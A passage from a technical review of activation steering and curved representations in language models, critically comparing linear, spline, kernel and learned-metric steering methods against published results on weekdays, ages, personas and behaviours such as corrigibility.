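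The most striking result, corrigibility on Phi, depends on linear steering failing almost completely. Linear steering moved none of the four behaviours on Phi by more than 2.9 points, yet at the same layer it raised the trait scores by 61 to 90 points. The failure may be due to something in the multiple-choice setup, such as the choice of layer for that task. I'd want a linear baseline tuned over several layers before attributing the 91-point gap to curvature.

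### Does distortion predict the advantage?

Subtracting the linear result from the Curveball result gives the advantage for each of the four concepts with a measured ratio:

| Concept | Advantage on Llama | Advantage on Phi |
|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | +31 | +12.0 |
| Wealth-seeking | +13 | +4.4 |
| Self-awareness | +10 | +24.8 |
| Corrigibility | −4 | +91.3 |

The order of the concepts is nearly reversed between the two models, with a rank correlation of −0.8. Distortion could predict both columns only if its own order were also nearly reversed. Four concepts are also too few for a convincing test, since two random rankings of four items match perfectly 1 time in 24.

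Raval and colleagues suggest a different check, which needs no geodesics. For each concept, they correlated the length of the Curveball step at each activation with the distance from that activation to its counterpart in the other class. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.54 for self-awareness, power-seeking and wealth-seeking, between 0 and 0.14 for the four traits, and −0.42 for corrigibility. This matches the Llama results for behaviours, where corrigibility was the exception. The check works less well for traits, because rudeness had the highest correlation of the four but the worst result on Llama.

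To examine more closely why Curveball steering works, they used corrigibility on Llama, the one behaviour for which it did worse. They clustered the activations without the behaviour, computed a separate steering vector for each cluster, and found that these differed from the overall vector. But flat data can produce the same pattern. If the two answers to a question scatter independently, a cluster to the left of the average will have a steering vector that points further to the right.

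### A sphere that shrinks while the steps don't

The best evidence for a link between curvature and steering seems to come from synthetic data, where the true shape is known. Raval and colleagues placed two classes on patches of a sphere of radius 10/κ, projected them into 512 dimensions, and varied κ from 0.1 to 20. When κ was above 10, Curveball steering left points about three times closer to the data than linear steering did. Across all settings, it got at least roughly as close to the target class as linear steering in 72.9% of cases.

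Raising κ shrinks the sphere's radius from 100 to 0.5, but the steering strength always ranges from 0 to 20. If the projection preserves lengths, a step of 20 is a fifth of the radius on the largest sphere and 40 times the radius on the smallest. No two points on the smallest sphere are more than 1 apart, so any linear step longer than 2, which covers 90% of the range of strengths, must leave a point further from the target than it started. A projection that stretches lengths would change these numbers, but the step would still grow 200-fold relative to the radius.

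The experiment therefore confounds curvature with overshooting. Two flat patches that shrank by the same factor would also make linear steering fail.

Curveball steering is protected against overshooting in this test because it converts components back to an activation by taking a weighted average of training points, which always lies within the region they span. Even with the residual added, the total move cannot exceed the width of the data. A fair test would keep the step proportional to the radius, give linear steering the same limit, and include flat patches of every size.

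### Kernel steering in larger models

In *Kernelized Activation Steering*, Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026) compare steering by a single vector with another kernel method, which pulls each activation towards nearby examples of the behaviour and pushes it away from nearby examples without it. They chose the layer, strength and kernel for each behaviour on 50 validation questions and tested on 50 others, while a system prompt discouraged the behaviour. The table gives the probability, in percent, of the answer that matches the behaviour.

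| Behaviour | Gemma 2 9B, one vector | Gemma 2 9B, kernel | Mistral 7B, one vector | Mistral 7B, kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 81.4 | 81.7 | 53.9 | 70.8 |
| Corrigibility | 71.0 | 84.9 | 80.1 | 92.9 |
| Hallucination | 93.3 | 97.1 | 69.4 | 85.9 |
| Myopic reward | 91.1 | 91.0 | 43.8 | 83.9 |
| Survival instinct | 73.2 | 75.5 | 71.4 | 73.7 |
| Sycophancy | 73.1 | 73.1 | 79.3 | 80.3 |

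A tuned single-vector baseline does well in Gemma, where the kernel helps much only for corrigibility. In Mistral, the kernel adds 13 to 40 points for four of the six behaviours. Myopic reward, a preference for smaller but sooner rewards, gains the most in Mistral and nothing in Gemma. Whether it needs nonlinear steering therefore depends on the model, although Gemma's single vector already reached 91%, which left little room for improvement.

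Abdullaev and colleagues did not measure distortion, and their gains don't require curvature. In their illustration, the target activations form two separate clusters, and a single average vector moves every activation into the empty space between them. A rival method in the same comparison that explicitly sorts activations into clusters had the best average on Gemma, at 84.4% versus 83.9% for the kernel method.

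Simpler measurements can predict how well a single steering vector works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores how well a linear readout can recover a concept from activations passed directly through the model's output layer. The score's rank correlation with the maximum steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 across five models. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that, across 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, steering works better when the differences between paired activations point in similar directions and when the two classes overlap less along the steering vector.

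None of these measures isolates the effect of bending. For example, if every difference is a shared step of length 1 plus independent noise of length 3, its cosine similarity with the shared step is only about 0.32, even in a flat space. But these measures take much less computation than a geodesic, so the distortion ratio is worth computing only if it predicts better than they do.

### Distances between personas

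Xu and colleagues compared their graph distances between personas with differences in how the personas behave. The personas answered 48 multiple-choice and 102 open-ended questions about situations such as a friend's risky investment offer. The behavioural distance between two personas is a weighted average of how often they chose different options (one third) and how much the text of their open-ended answers differed (two thirds).

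The researchers then built 10,000 triplets. For each persona, they picked one from the 5% that behaved most like it and one from the 20% that behaved least like it, with the second at least three times as far away as the first. On a sample of 200 triplets, human judges agreed with the automatic label 86% of the time.

The table divides the results into quarters by the ratio of weighted graph distance to straight-line distance. Each cell gives the percentage of triplets in which the similar pair is closer together by straight-line distance, followed by the percentage for graph distance.

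| Ratio | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 63.8, 65.2 | 63.1, 64.3 | 62.3, 63.4 |
| Second quarter | 62.5, 66.3 | 61.8, 66.0 | 61.0, 65.3 |
| Third quarter | 61.3, 68.8 | 60.5, 67.4 | 59.6, 65.8 |
| Highest quarter | 58.9, 70.6 | 57.8, 69.1 | 56.7, 67.8 |

Graph distance improves on straight-line distance by 11 to 12 percentage points in the highest quarter and by 1 to 1.5 in the lowest. The pattern is the same in all three models. In the overall results, it also holds for the multiple-choice answers alone, so it doesn't come from comparing one set of text vectors with another.

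However, part of the pattern follows from the sorting. Where the ratio is close to its typical value, the two distances mostly agree, so neither can do much better than the other. Any useful correction to straight-line distance will show its largest gains where it changes the distance most, whether or not it involves curvature. One could check this by sorting the pairs by how much a flat rescaling of the directions changes their distance. If the gains from that rescaling are just as concentrated, the differences between the quarters are little evidence of curvature.

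The gain also varies by type of persona, at about 8 points for fictional characters and about 5 for professions such as teachers and doctors. The fictional characters are rarer and more isolated, so a path through observed points may help them simply by avoiding empty regions.

In the steering experiments, people rated the naturalness of dialogues from personas partway between two others. For pairs with high ratios, the average score was 3.91 out of 5 when the path followed the graph and 3.18 when it was straight. For pairs with low ratios, the scores were 3.72 and 3.65. Xu and colleagues recommend following the graph when the ratio exceeds 1.2, but their ratio mixes units, so that threshold can't be applied to another dataset.

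The check on known shapes is less reassuring than it looks. On 5,000 points from an ordinary sphere, the estimated distances had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the true distances along the surface. Straight-line distance would have had a rank correlation of exactly 1, because on a sphere it always increases with surface distance.

### Conditions for a fair comparison

A comparison between concepts should use the same units for both lengths. It should also use one model and one layer, or show the ratio at every layer for every concept. If each concept is measured at its own best layer, a difference in the ratio may come from the layers rather than the concepts. Raval and colleagues kept the layer fixed within each model.

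The samples should match in number of questions, format and variety of subjects. Multiple-choice answers and open-ended replies are not comparable, so the four behaviours and four traits would need separate comparisons even if all eight had ratios. Sample size matters more for nonlinear methods. In the 36-behaviour study, about 150 pairs were enough for a stable steering vector in most cases, while Curveball steering uses 1,500 to 2,000 activations. When Abdullaev and colleagues tried it on a different task with 256, it had little effect at the selected settings, and they suggest that the small sample may be the reason.

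Samples should also cover a similar range of each concept. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) fitted curves to attributes in a text-to-image model and measured how much of each curve's variation a straight-line fit misses. Over the full range, the share was 25% for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression, and it shrank over narrower ranges. On a circle, these shares would correspond to arcs of roughly 215 and 165 degrees, though the real bends may be smaller because uneven spacing along a straight line also raises the measure. Sampling hair only from mildly wavy to very curly, but expressions over their full range, could easily reverse which concept has the larger share.

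Comparisons should also account for class separation, because a gap between the classes can inflate the ratio. One can measure the separation as the distance between the class averages in standard deviations and compare concepts with similar values. Alternatively, one can use only pairs of points within a class.

Each concept needs its own matched flat cloud. If one concept has a ratio of 1.6 and its flat cloud has 1.5, while another has 1.3 and its cloud has 1.05, the second shows stronger evidence of bending even though its ratio is smaller. Error bars on the difference should come from repeated fits, not from the 500 pairs.

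### What a difference says about a single direction

A difference that remains under these conditions indicates how well one global direction can follow the concept. For an arc of a circle, the best single direction runs straight from one end to the other. It matches the curve's direction in the middle and deviates from it most at the ends. The table shows the deviation for several ratios between the two ends.

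| Ratio | Total turn of the curve | Largest error in direction | Share of a small step that follows the curve at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 62° | 31° | 86% |
| 1.10 | 86° | 43° | 73% |
| 1.20 | 118° | 59° | 52% |
| 1.57 | 180° | 90° | 0% |

At a ratio of 1.2, nearly half of each small step is lost at the ends of such an arc. Other shapes with the same ratio can lose more or less, so the table is only a guide to scale.

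A single direction can still work well for a strongly bent concept if steering only needs to get from one end to the other. Adding the difference between two class averages moves the first average exactly to the second, whatever the shape between them. Bending matters more for intermediate values and for activations that start elsewhere on the curve. This may be why linear steering did so well on exaggerated humour and rudeness.

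The ratio describes how activations vary across the texts for a concept, not how important or dangerous the concept is. In these datasets, the model reads power-seeking answers that another model wrote, so a high ratio for power-seeking would not be evidence that the model itself seeks power.

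## Steering along the curve to test its effect on output

A curve in a model's activations may not affect the model's output. For example, the centroids for ages could bend through dimensions that no later layer uses. The distortion ratio would then be irrelevant to the model's behavior, even if it were measured perfectly.

To test whether the bend in the curve affects later layers, researchers replace an activation with a point on the curve, let the rest of the network run as usual, and record the output. They then do the same with points on the straight line between the curve's two ends. If the bend makes no difference to later layers, both routes will give similar outputs.

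### Fifty steps from one weekday to another

Wurgaft and colleagues ran this comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, using the splines they had fitted through the centroids for weekdays, months, letters and ages. For each pair of values, they took 50 points along the spline and 50 along the straight line. They inserted each point into layer 28 at the last token of 16 different prompts and averaged the 16 outputs. They tested all 42 ordered pairs of weekdays and a random sample of 50 pairs for the other tasks.

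Steering along the spline from Monday to Thursday moved the probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Steering along straight lines made it jump between days that aren't adjacent, an effect called teleportation. Near the middle of a straight line, tokens unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any weekday.

A flat circle alone would not cause these jumps. On a perfect circle of radius r, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is only 0.22r from the centre, so the signal for every day is weak and an unrelated token could easily score higher. But the point's projection is 0.20r onto Tuesday and Wednesday and only 0.05r onto Monday and Thursday, so a linear readout would still pass through the days in the right order.

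On the six-dimensional weekday curve predicted from word counts, by contrast, a linear readout jumps directly from Monday to Thursday. The midpoint of the straight line between them has a dot product of 0.56 with each of those two days, but only 0.38 with Tuesday and Wednesday. The jumps in Llama therefore suggest that its weekday curve bends through more than two dimensions, although nonlinear processing in the last few layers could also contribute.

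### Scoring how natural the outputs are

To put a number on the difference, Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each output was from the curve they had fitted to the model's ordinary outputs. The overlap of two distributions p and q is √(p₁q₁) + √(p₂q₂) + …, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The distance between them is −log(overlap). The naturalness score takes the distance from each of the 50 outputs to the nearest point on the output curve and adds them up:

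E = Σₜ min over q of [ −log Σᵢ √(pᵢ(t) qᵢ) ].

A lower score means more natural output. To interpret the scores, suppose an output matches the curve except that a share s of its probability has gone to unrelated tokens. The overlap is then √(1 − s) and the distance −½ log(1 − s). The last two columns of the table give the value of s that would produce each score if s were the same at every step.

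| Task | Score, spline | Score, straight line | Share, spline | Share, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 9% | 24% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 19% | 42% |

The spline's score is lower by a factor of 2.6 to 3.0 on every task. But the straight line's score, averaged over the path, is still low on weekdays and months, and the spline's is fairly high on ages. Wurgaft and colleagues don't report the score for unsteered outputs, which would show how far outputs normally are from the fitted curve.

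Steering along the straight line also replaced the whole activation, while steering along the spline replaced only its top 64 principal components and left the rest unchanged. This makes no difference for weekdays and letters, which have so few prompts that the top 64 components capture all the variation in their activations. The ages task has 909 prompts, so there the straight line lost information that the spline kept, which may partly explain the straight line's worse score.

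### Would any order do?

The score uses the nearest point on the output curve, wherever that point is, so a path can score low without following the curve in order. An output that stayed at Monday for 25 steps and then switched to Thursday for the next 25 would score close to zero, even though the switch is as abrupt as possible. The score therefore measures strange blends of answers and unrelated tokens, while jumps are visible only in the plots.

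The spline would probably do better than the straight line even for a concept with no order. Suppose seven cities have centroids that are all equally far apart, and the model is always certain of its answer. If both curves were fitted with the cities in alphabetical order, steering along the activation curve from the first city to the fourth would take the output through the second and third, staying close to the output curve. The straight line would skip them. If the output shifted evenly from the first city to the fourth, the straight line would score about 7.7, higher than the real score for letters. The plots would show smooth transitions along the curve and teleportation along the line.

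The same problem affected the correlations between distances along the two curves. Wurgaft and colleagues could address it by refitting both curves with the values in a shuffled order. If the spline's advantage were just as large, it would come from routing the path through known answers. They could also steer in straight segments from each centroid to the next. If this scored as well as the spline, the smooth arcs between the centroids would add nothing.

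### Starting from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 outputs along the output curve, for example from Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from the straight line and could change only the first 32 principal components. They used the activation spline only afterwards, for comparison.

They then computed an R² that is 1 if the path found by the search lies exactly on the activation spline.

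| Task | Path found by the search | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search moved towards the spline on every task. This is better evidence than the naturalness score, because the search could have found quite different activations with the same outputs. However, the R² doesn't measure drift in directions that the spline doesn't use. The target outputs also included those for Friday and Saturday, and it isn't surprising that activations producing Friday's output are close to Friday's centroid. On the age task, more than half of the variation along the path remains unexplained.

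Goodfire, the company where much of this team works, points out that the two geometries did not have to match at all. However, they could match in the order of their values much more easily than in their shape.

### A car in a valley

The video model of a car in a valley gives a more direct test. Its image encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers. Wurgaft and colleagues moved from the encoding for position −0.4 to the one for 0.4 in 20 steps and decoded a frame at each step. The car moved smoothly up the hill when the steps followed the fitted curve. When they followed the straight line instead, the car became blurred or appeared in an ambiguous place, and then jumped to the end.

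Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes large "voids" between parts of the curve, and points in these voids decode to garbled frames. Some straight lines cross a different part of the curve, and the car then appears at the position for that part. Anyone can check this result by looking at whether a frame shows a car in one place, without using a fitted output curve.

The reverse test is much weaker here because this model's "outputs" are calculated from distances to the activation curve, so the search will naturally end up near it. The activations it found were on average 0.29 from the curve, compared with 2.22 for the straight line.

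### Three ways to measure a step

Wurgaft and colleagues describe all three routes as shortest paths, each under a different metric. If a metric assigns a matrix G to each point, a small step v has length √(vᵀGv). The three choices are:

| Route | Metric G |
|---|---|
| Straight line | I |
| Along the activations | I / (αρ + β) |
| Based on outputs | JᵀJ + εI |

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves ordinary lengths unchanged, and ρ is the density of natural activations at that point. J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation, and α, β and ε are positive constants.

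The density metric makes paths through empty regions longer. With α = 1 and β = 0.01, a step of length 1 keeps a length of about 1 where ρ is 1, but its length becomes 10 where ρ is 0. If the straight line between two points runs entirely through empty space, following the curve is shorter as long as the distortion ratio is below 10. Whether the shortest path follows the curve therefore depends on constants that the researcher sets. Wurgaft and colleagues followed their spline and did not compute shortest paths under this metric, so the metric is more an interpretation of their method than a part of it.

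The output metric measures a step by how much it changes the model's output, which is the pullback idea applied to the rest of the network instead of a decoder. If the output is seven weekday probabilities plus one for everything else, it can vary in only seven directions, because the eight numbers must add up to 1. In at least 4,089 of the 4,096 activation dimensions, a small step doesn't change the output, so its length is zero. A path could extend any distance in those dimensions without getting longer under this metric, and there would be no unique shortest path. The regulariser εI prevents this by giving every step some length.

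The same fact limits what we can learn about steering vectors from behaviour. *Activation Flow* (2026) cites a result by Venkatesh and Kurapath that different vectors at one layer can produce, to a first approximation, the same change in behaviour. It also describes FishBack, a method that steers in small steps under an output-based metric until a concept reaches a target probability.

Using the whole vocabulary removes most of the restriction on directions, but the metric still needs a regulariser. Mabrok derives the metric for the last layer, where each token t has a vector wₜ and its score is the dot product of wₜ with the activation. The squared length of a step v is then the variance of wₜ · v over tokens drawn from the model's output distribution. Apart from a constant factor, this is the same as measuring small steps by Hellinger distance. If two tokens each have a probability of 50%,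 the variance is 0.25 times the squared difference between their values of wₜ · v. If the probabilities are 99% and 1%, it is 0.0099 times that squared difference, so the same step is only a fifth as long. When the model is almost certain of its answer, nearly every small step has a length close to zero.

Under the output metric, the shortest path between two distributions usually skips the answers in between. The path from certainty about Monday to certainty about Thursday shifts probability directly from Monday to Thursday, without giving any to Tuesday. An output-based path follows the weekday curve only if it is restricted to outputs the model ordinarily produces. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same in the video model, where paths based on unrestricted outputs left the activation curve and returned to it as the restriction grew stronger.

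### Steering the mean of a bell curve

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested straight steering on a task where the correct output is known exactly. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next one closely match that bell curve. When the mean ranges from 300 to 700 and the standard deviation is 100, the activations lie along a curve.

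They then steered last-layer activations from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. With steering along a straight line, the output's spread was far larger than 100 when its mean reached 500. Steering along a spline through the centroids mostly kept the spread near 100. They plot both results but don't give numerical values for the spread.

A model that reproduced bell curves perfectly could be steered in a straight line without this widening. Leaving aside the final normalisation, the last layer computes log-probabilities as weighted sums of activations, so averaging two activations averages their log-probabilities. For a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the log-probability of x is −(x − μ)²/2σ² plus a constant. Averaging this for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly a bell curve with mean 500 and the same standard deviation.

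One possible explanation is that the model's tails are too thick. Suppose the probability it assigns to any number from 0 to 999 never falls below about 1% of the peak. The standard deviation is then about 120 at each end of the path and about 220 halfway along. Small errors in the probabilities the model assigns to the far tail have a large effect on the average of two log-probabilities. Steering along the spline avoids this problem because the centroids near a mean of 500 come from prompts with that mean.

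The model can also produce broad distributions without steering, when the evidence in its context changes. Sarfati and colleagues gave it 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300 and then switched to a mean of 700. The mean of its output moved quickly, but the spread increased and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Straight steering is therefore a poor imitation of a model that has been given only numbers around 500, but it may not be a bad imitation of one that is adjusting to a new mean.

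They also tested whether the mean and the spread combine by addition. They fitted a separate curve for each and added the two displacements to predict the centroid for new combinations. The predictions clearly missed the real centroids, so changing both at once requires a fitted surface rather than two separate curves.

### Learning the route without labelled centroids

In May 2026, Oozeer and colleagues aimed to steer along the geometry without an ordered list of centroids. They train an encoder that turns each activation into a short list of numbers, one for each possible answer. Training makes the distance between two encoded activations match the Hellinger distance between the model's outputs for the same two prompts. They then use the encoder's pullback metric in place of the output metric, which is about six times slower because it needs derivatives through the last layers of the language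 model.

To find a route, they start with 50 steps along the straight line and move the points in between until the path is as short as possible under the learned metric. The encoder needs a list of the possible answers but no label for each prompt and no order. (The ends of each path in their tests are still labelled centroids.)

They compared the learned route with a straight line and a spline on the same four tasks. The naturalness scores here appear to be averages over the path instead of sums, so they are not directly comparable with those in the earlier table.

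| Measure | Route | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness score | straight line | 0.101 | 0.112 | 0.026 | 0.188 |
| | spline | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.208 |
| | learned | 0.009 | 0.046 | 0.035 | 0.531 |
| Target's probability at the end | line or spline | 0.049 | 0.128 | 0.060 | 0.138 |
| | learned | 0.202 | 0.467 | 0.074 | 0.785 |
| Target most likely at the end | line or spline | 29% | 100% | 42% | 100% |
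| | learned | 76% | 100% | 48% | 100% |

Oozeer and colleagues conclude that their method reliably reaches the target on all four tasks and takes a more natural route on the two tasks with few possible answers. "Reliably" is too strong a word for the letters task, where the target is the most likely token at the end of fewer than half the paths. On the other two tasks, letters and ages, the learned route is the least natural of the three.

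The choice of route does not affect the comparison at the end of the path. All three routes end at the same centroid, but the learned route replaces the whole activation, while the other two replace only 64 principal components. Oozeer and colleagues admit that this difference explains part of their advantage. At the end point it must explain all of it, because a straight line that replaced the whole activation would finish at exactly the same activation.

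The unequal replacement probably also explains why the spline does no better than the straight line. The weekday scores of Wurgaft and colleagues, divided by 50, are 0.007 for the spline and 0.019 for the straight line, both far below the 0.101 that Oozeer and colleagues report. With 1,029 varied prompts instead of 49, the top 64 components leave out much of what distinguishes one prompt from another, so neither the spline nor the straight line steers the model properly. Oozeer and colleagues also trained 22 other encoders that worked within 64 components, and none noticeably steered the model.

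This doesn't refute the earlier result, but it illustrates the problem with the score. A method can stay close to the output curve simply by barely changing the output. Oozeer and colleagues use this to explain why the other two routes score better on letters and ages.

For ages, another reason may be that the output shifts directly from the starting age to the target, as the output metric allows. The output along the learned route moves a total Hellinger distance of 1.095, close to the 1.11 of the shortest possible path between two distributions with no overlap, and the route visits only 14% of the ages in between. We'd expect both figures from a direct shift. This can't be the whole explanation, since a direct shift would average about 0.11 on the naturalness score and the actual figure is 0.531.

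It is also unclear how much the learned routes bend. Oozeer and colleagues set ε to 0.001, so the regulariser alone gives a straight path between centroids 10 units apart a length of 0.32. That is similar to the total change in output along their weekday routes, so the regulariser could be keeping the paths fairly straight. They don't report results for other values of ε or how far the learned routes are from the straight lines they started from. The close agreement between the learned and exact metrics on weekdays is less impressive if neither path moved far. Running the straight line again with the whole activation replaced, which they list as a next step, would answer most of these questions.

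### Beyond weekdays and ages

In the language-model experiments, every concept has a known scale or layout, and its values are the model's possible answers, so we can say what a natural output halfway along the path would look like. Wurgaft and colleagues name refusal, sycophancy and persuasion as untested concepts. The effect of steering these would be spread over a whole reply instead of one token.

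Most of the language-model results also come from Llama 3.1 8B, although Wurgaft and colleagues tested the 70B version on weekday questions that add as many as 20 days. The centroids formed a stack of rings, one for each range of numbers added. Moving around a ring kept the days in order, and the output was less certain on the rings for larger numbers. This suggests that the weekday result carries over to a larger model, but the test used the same concept and the same family of models.

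Xu and colleagues steer between personas, which have no natural scale. One of their measures is how close each intermediate point is to an observed persona. A path through observed personas has a built-in advantage on that measure, much as a spline through centroids does on the naturalness score, so their human ratings of the dialogues are more informative.

Using a curve in practice also requires a way to start from an arbitrary activation instead of a centroid. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* does this in text-to-image models. If γ(z) is the point on the curve at position z, the method estimates the position z of the current activation x and changes x to

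x + γ(z + a) − γ(z),

where a is the amount of steering. This adds a displacement and keeps everything else in the activation. If the curve is a straight line with direction w, the displacement is aw for every activation, which is ordinary steering. Comparing the two is then fair, because both methods change the activation in the same way and only the shape of the curve differs.

Studies of ordinary steering vectors use better controls than the curve experiments. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares real vectors with three kinds of substitute: vectors of the same length, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and vectors that disrupt the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. The real vectors changed the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while all three substitutes had an effect close to zero. For a curve, the equivalents would be a random path of the same length, a spline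 through the centroids in shuffled order, and a path that disrupts unrelated prompts equally. The shuffled spline matters most, because it would show whether the order of the concept contributes anything beyond the centroids themselves.

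## Choosing probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders for curved data

Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all use straight directions, but curvature in the data affects them differently. A probe can still work on data with a bend that makes a steering vector useless, so each tool needs its own check.

### Probes that read one number

A linear probe with a single output can fit a concept's value exactly only if that value rises steadily along some direction. If the values are instead evenly spaced along an arc of a circle, with no noise, the probe's best fit follows the sine of the angle measured from the middle of the arc.

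| Total turn of the arc | R² of the probe | Error at each end, as a share of the full range |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.999 | 2% |
| 180° | 0.986 | 9% |
| 270° | 0.90 | 25% |
| 360° | 0.61 | 50% |

A linear probe can reach an R² of 0.986 even when the data lie on a half-circle. If the years 1950 to 2020 lay on one, the probe would place 1950 at about 1957 and 2020 at about 2013. It would also barely distinguish 2019 from 2020, because the curve there runs almost perpendicular to the probe's direction. A plot of error against the true value shows these errors, which are not visible in R² alone. Noise scatters the errors around zero everywhere, but a bend makes them too high over one stretch of values and too low over the next.

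As on the weekday circle, a second output that reads the cosine removes these errors.

### Letting the probe choose its outputs

Sine and cosine are the right outputs for a circle, but usually one doesn't know the shape in advance. The Manifold Probe, which Modell used to separate the decades in Llama 2 7B, learns the outputs from the data. It looks for a function f of the concept value z, together with weights w and an offset b, that minimise the average of

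(f(z) − w · x − b)²,

where x is the activation. The function must have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise f = 0 would win. The probe then looks for the next most predictable function that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on. On a circle with evenly spread values, it would find the sine and cosine by itself.

Next, the probe regresses the activations on each function to find the direction u along which the model writes it. The estimated curve is

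φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

A good probe's weights can make a bad steering vector because the reading direction w and the writing direction u can differ a lot. Suppose a model writes a concept along (1, 0) and something unrelated along (1, 1). The weights (1, −1) read the concept perfectly because the unrelated part cancels. But adding (1, −1) to an activation raises the concept by 2 and lowers the unrelated quantity by 1.

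The Manifold Probe ranks functions by how well a linear readout predicts them, while PCA ranks directions by variance and may put an unrelated concept first. For the weekday curve predicted from word counts, the three waves have variances of about 0.18, 0.07 and 0.05 per direction. If every direction also had unrelated variance of 0.05, the probe's R² would be 0.79, 0.58 and 0.51 for the three waves. The probe would therefore detect all three, including the two that a plot of the first two principal components leaves out.

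Modell fitted the probe to the last-token activations of 29,503 songs, films and books and 17,381 places in the US, using half of each set for testing. Some of the learned functions of the year were more predictable than the year itself. For places, three functions were much more predictable than the rest. After a rotation that made the learned functions as sparse as possible, many of them picked out single states. Predictability rose through the first half of the network and then levelled off. Adding vectors that trace the fitted time curve moved the model's answers about release dates towards chosen years, so the model uses at least part of what the probe found.

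The method assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the activation. If rock songs cluster in the 1970s, the fitted curve will include some information about genre, and a test set with the same imbalance won't reveal this. The prompts also name the creator, as in "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody". If the same creator appears in both the training and test sets, some of the test accuracy may come from recognising the creator. Balancing genres across years and testing on unseen creators would address both problems.

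### When one steering vector is not enough

When we use a steering vector, we assume that the same step changes the concept in the same way from every starting point. We can check this by measuring the angles between successive steps from one centroid to the next. The steps are parallel if the centroids lie on a straight line, but on the ideal weekday circle each step turns about 51 degrees from the last.

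Noise in the centroids can look like a sharp turn between consecutive steps. The steps from Monday to Tuesday and from Tuesday to Wednesday both use Tuesday's centroid, with opposite signs, so pure noise gives them an average cosine similarity of −0.5, equivalent to a 120-degree turn. Steps that share no centroid avoid this because their noise is independent and averages out. If the angles between such steps still grow steadily with distance along the scale, the concept is curved, and moving along a fitted curve should work better than using a single vector. If the steps' directions vary without any order, a curve is unlikely to help.

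Even then, a vector may fail for reasons unrelated to the concept's shape. To explain why the same vector can work on one input and fail on another, Gao (2026) proposes in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* that success also depends on where the activation lies in a plane perpendicular to the steering axis, with some sectors of the plane sensitive and others not.

Length also matters, because models rescale activations before using them. If the steering vector is perpendicular to the activation and equally long, their sum is 41% longer than the activation, and rescaling removes the extra length but leaves a 45-degree turn. Doubling the steering vector's length increases the turn only to 63 degrees. An alternative is to rotate activations towards the concept and keep their length fixed. A LessWrong post, *a geometric account of activation steering through angle*,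 notes that this has improved steering on several benchmarks, but questions whether the length must stay exactly fixed.

### One direction, four behaviours

In November 2026, Hewitt described a single vector trained to steer a language model towards four different tasks, one of which is writing with negative sentiment. The vector's length determines which task the model performs, so adding more of a steering vector doesn't always strengthen the same feature.

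In a second experiment, he trained two vectors that steer the model towards different tasks. Their sum steers it towards a third task unrelated to either, which breaks the rule that features combine by addition.

Hewitt disagrees with the objection that these vectors are unnatural because an optimiser searched for them and the model may never produce anything like them. He sees no reason to call the usual vectors more natural, whether they come from sparse autoencoders or from differences between averages. Averages in thousands of dimensions are odd too, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better with fewer side effects. He argues that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples, though he accepts that such a definition may exist.

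His doubts about the usual vectors have some support. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, took steering vectors for 950 concepts from four methods and broke each one into sparse autoencoder features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. In a dictionary of 16,000 features, a random list of 20 would include it about 0.1% of the time. This result could equally mean the autoencoder's features describe the concepts poorly, so it doesn't show which vectors are natural.

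The objection is still partly right, because Hewitt's experiments prove that such vectors exist but not that ordinary steering vectors often behave this way. Testing ordinary vectors at a range of lengths, and adding them in pairs, would show how common the problem is.

None of this is evidence of a curved manifold. The steered activations in the first experiment lie on a straight line, because Hewitt put them there. The nonlinearity is in how later layers respond. Networks contain many units of the form ReLU(t), which output t if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If t is the distance along the steering vector, three of them can make a detector for one range of lengths:

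ReLU(t − 1) − 2 ReLU(t − 2) + ReLU(t − 3).

This is 0 up to t = 1, rises to 1 at t = 2, and is 0 again from t = 3 onwards. Four such detectors at different lengths, each connected to a different behaviour, would reproduce his first result in a flat space.

The second result requires even less, only a single ReLU unit. If x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two vectors, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5) is 0 when only one vector is present at strength 1 and 0.5 when both are. The unit's output can then switch on a third behaviour and suppress the first two.

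Curvature describes where ordinary activations lie, which Hewitt's experiments don't measure. A low distortion ratio therefore doesn't show that a steering vector is safe to scale up or combine with others. Each strength and each combination needs direct tests that measure unintended behaviours as well as the intended one.

### Splitting an activation into straight and curved parts

Mackey and colleagues make the best recent case that linear tools capture most of what matters. They start from the fact that if a feature can become stronger or weaker, an activation can move along the feature's direction and stay on the manifold, so the direction belongs to the tangent space. An activation made only of such features therefore lies entirely in its own tangent space. By contrast, the vector from zero to a point on a circle centred at zero is perpendicular to the circle's tangent line at that point.

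For example, take the activation

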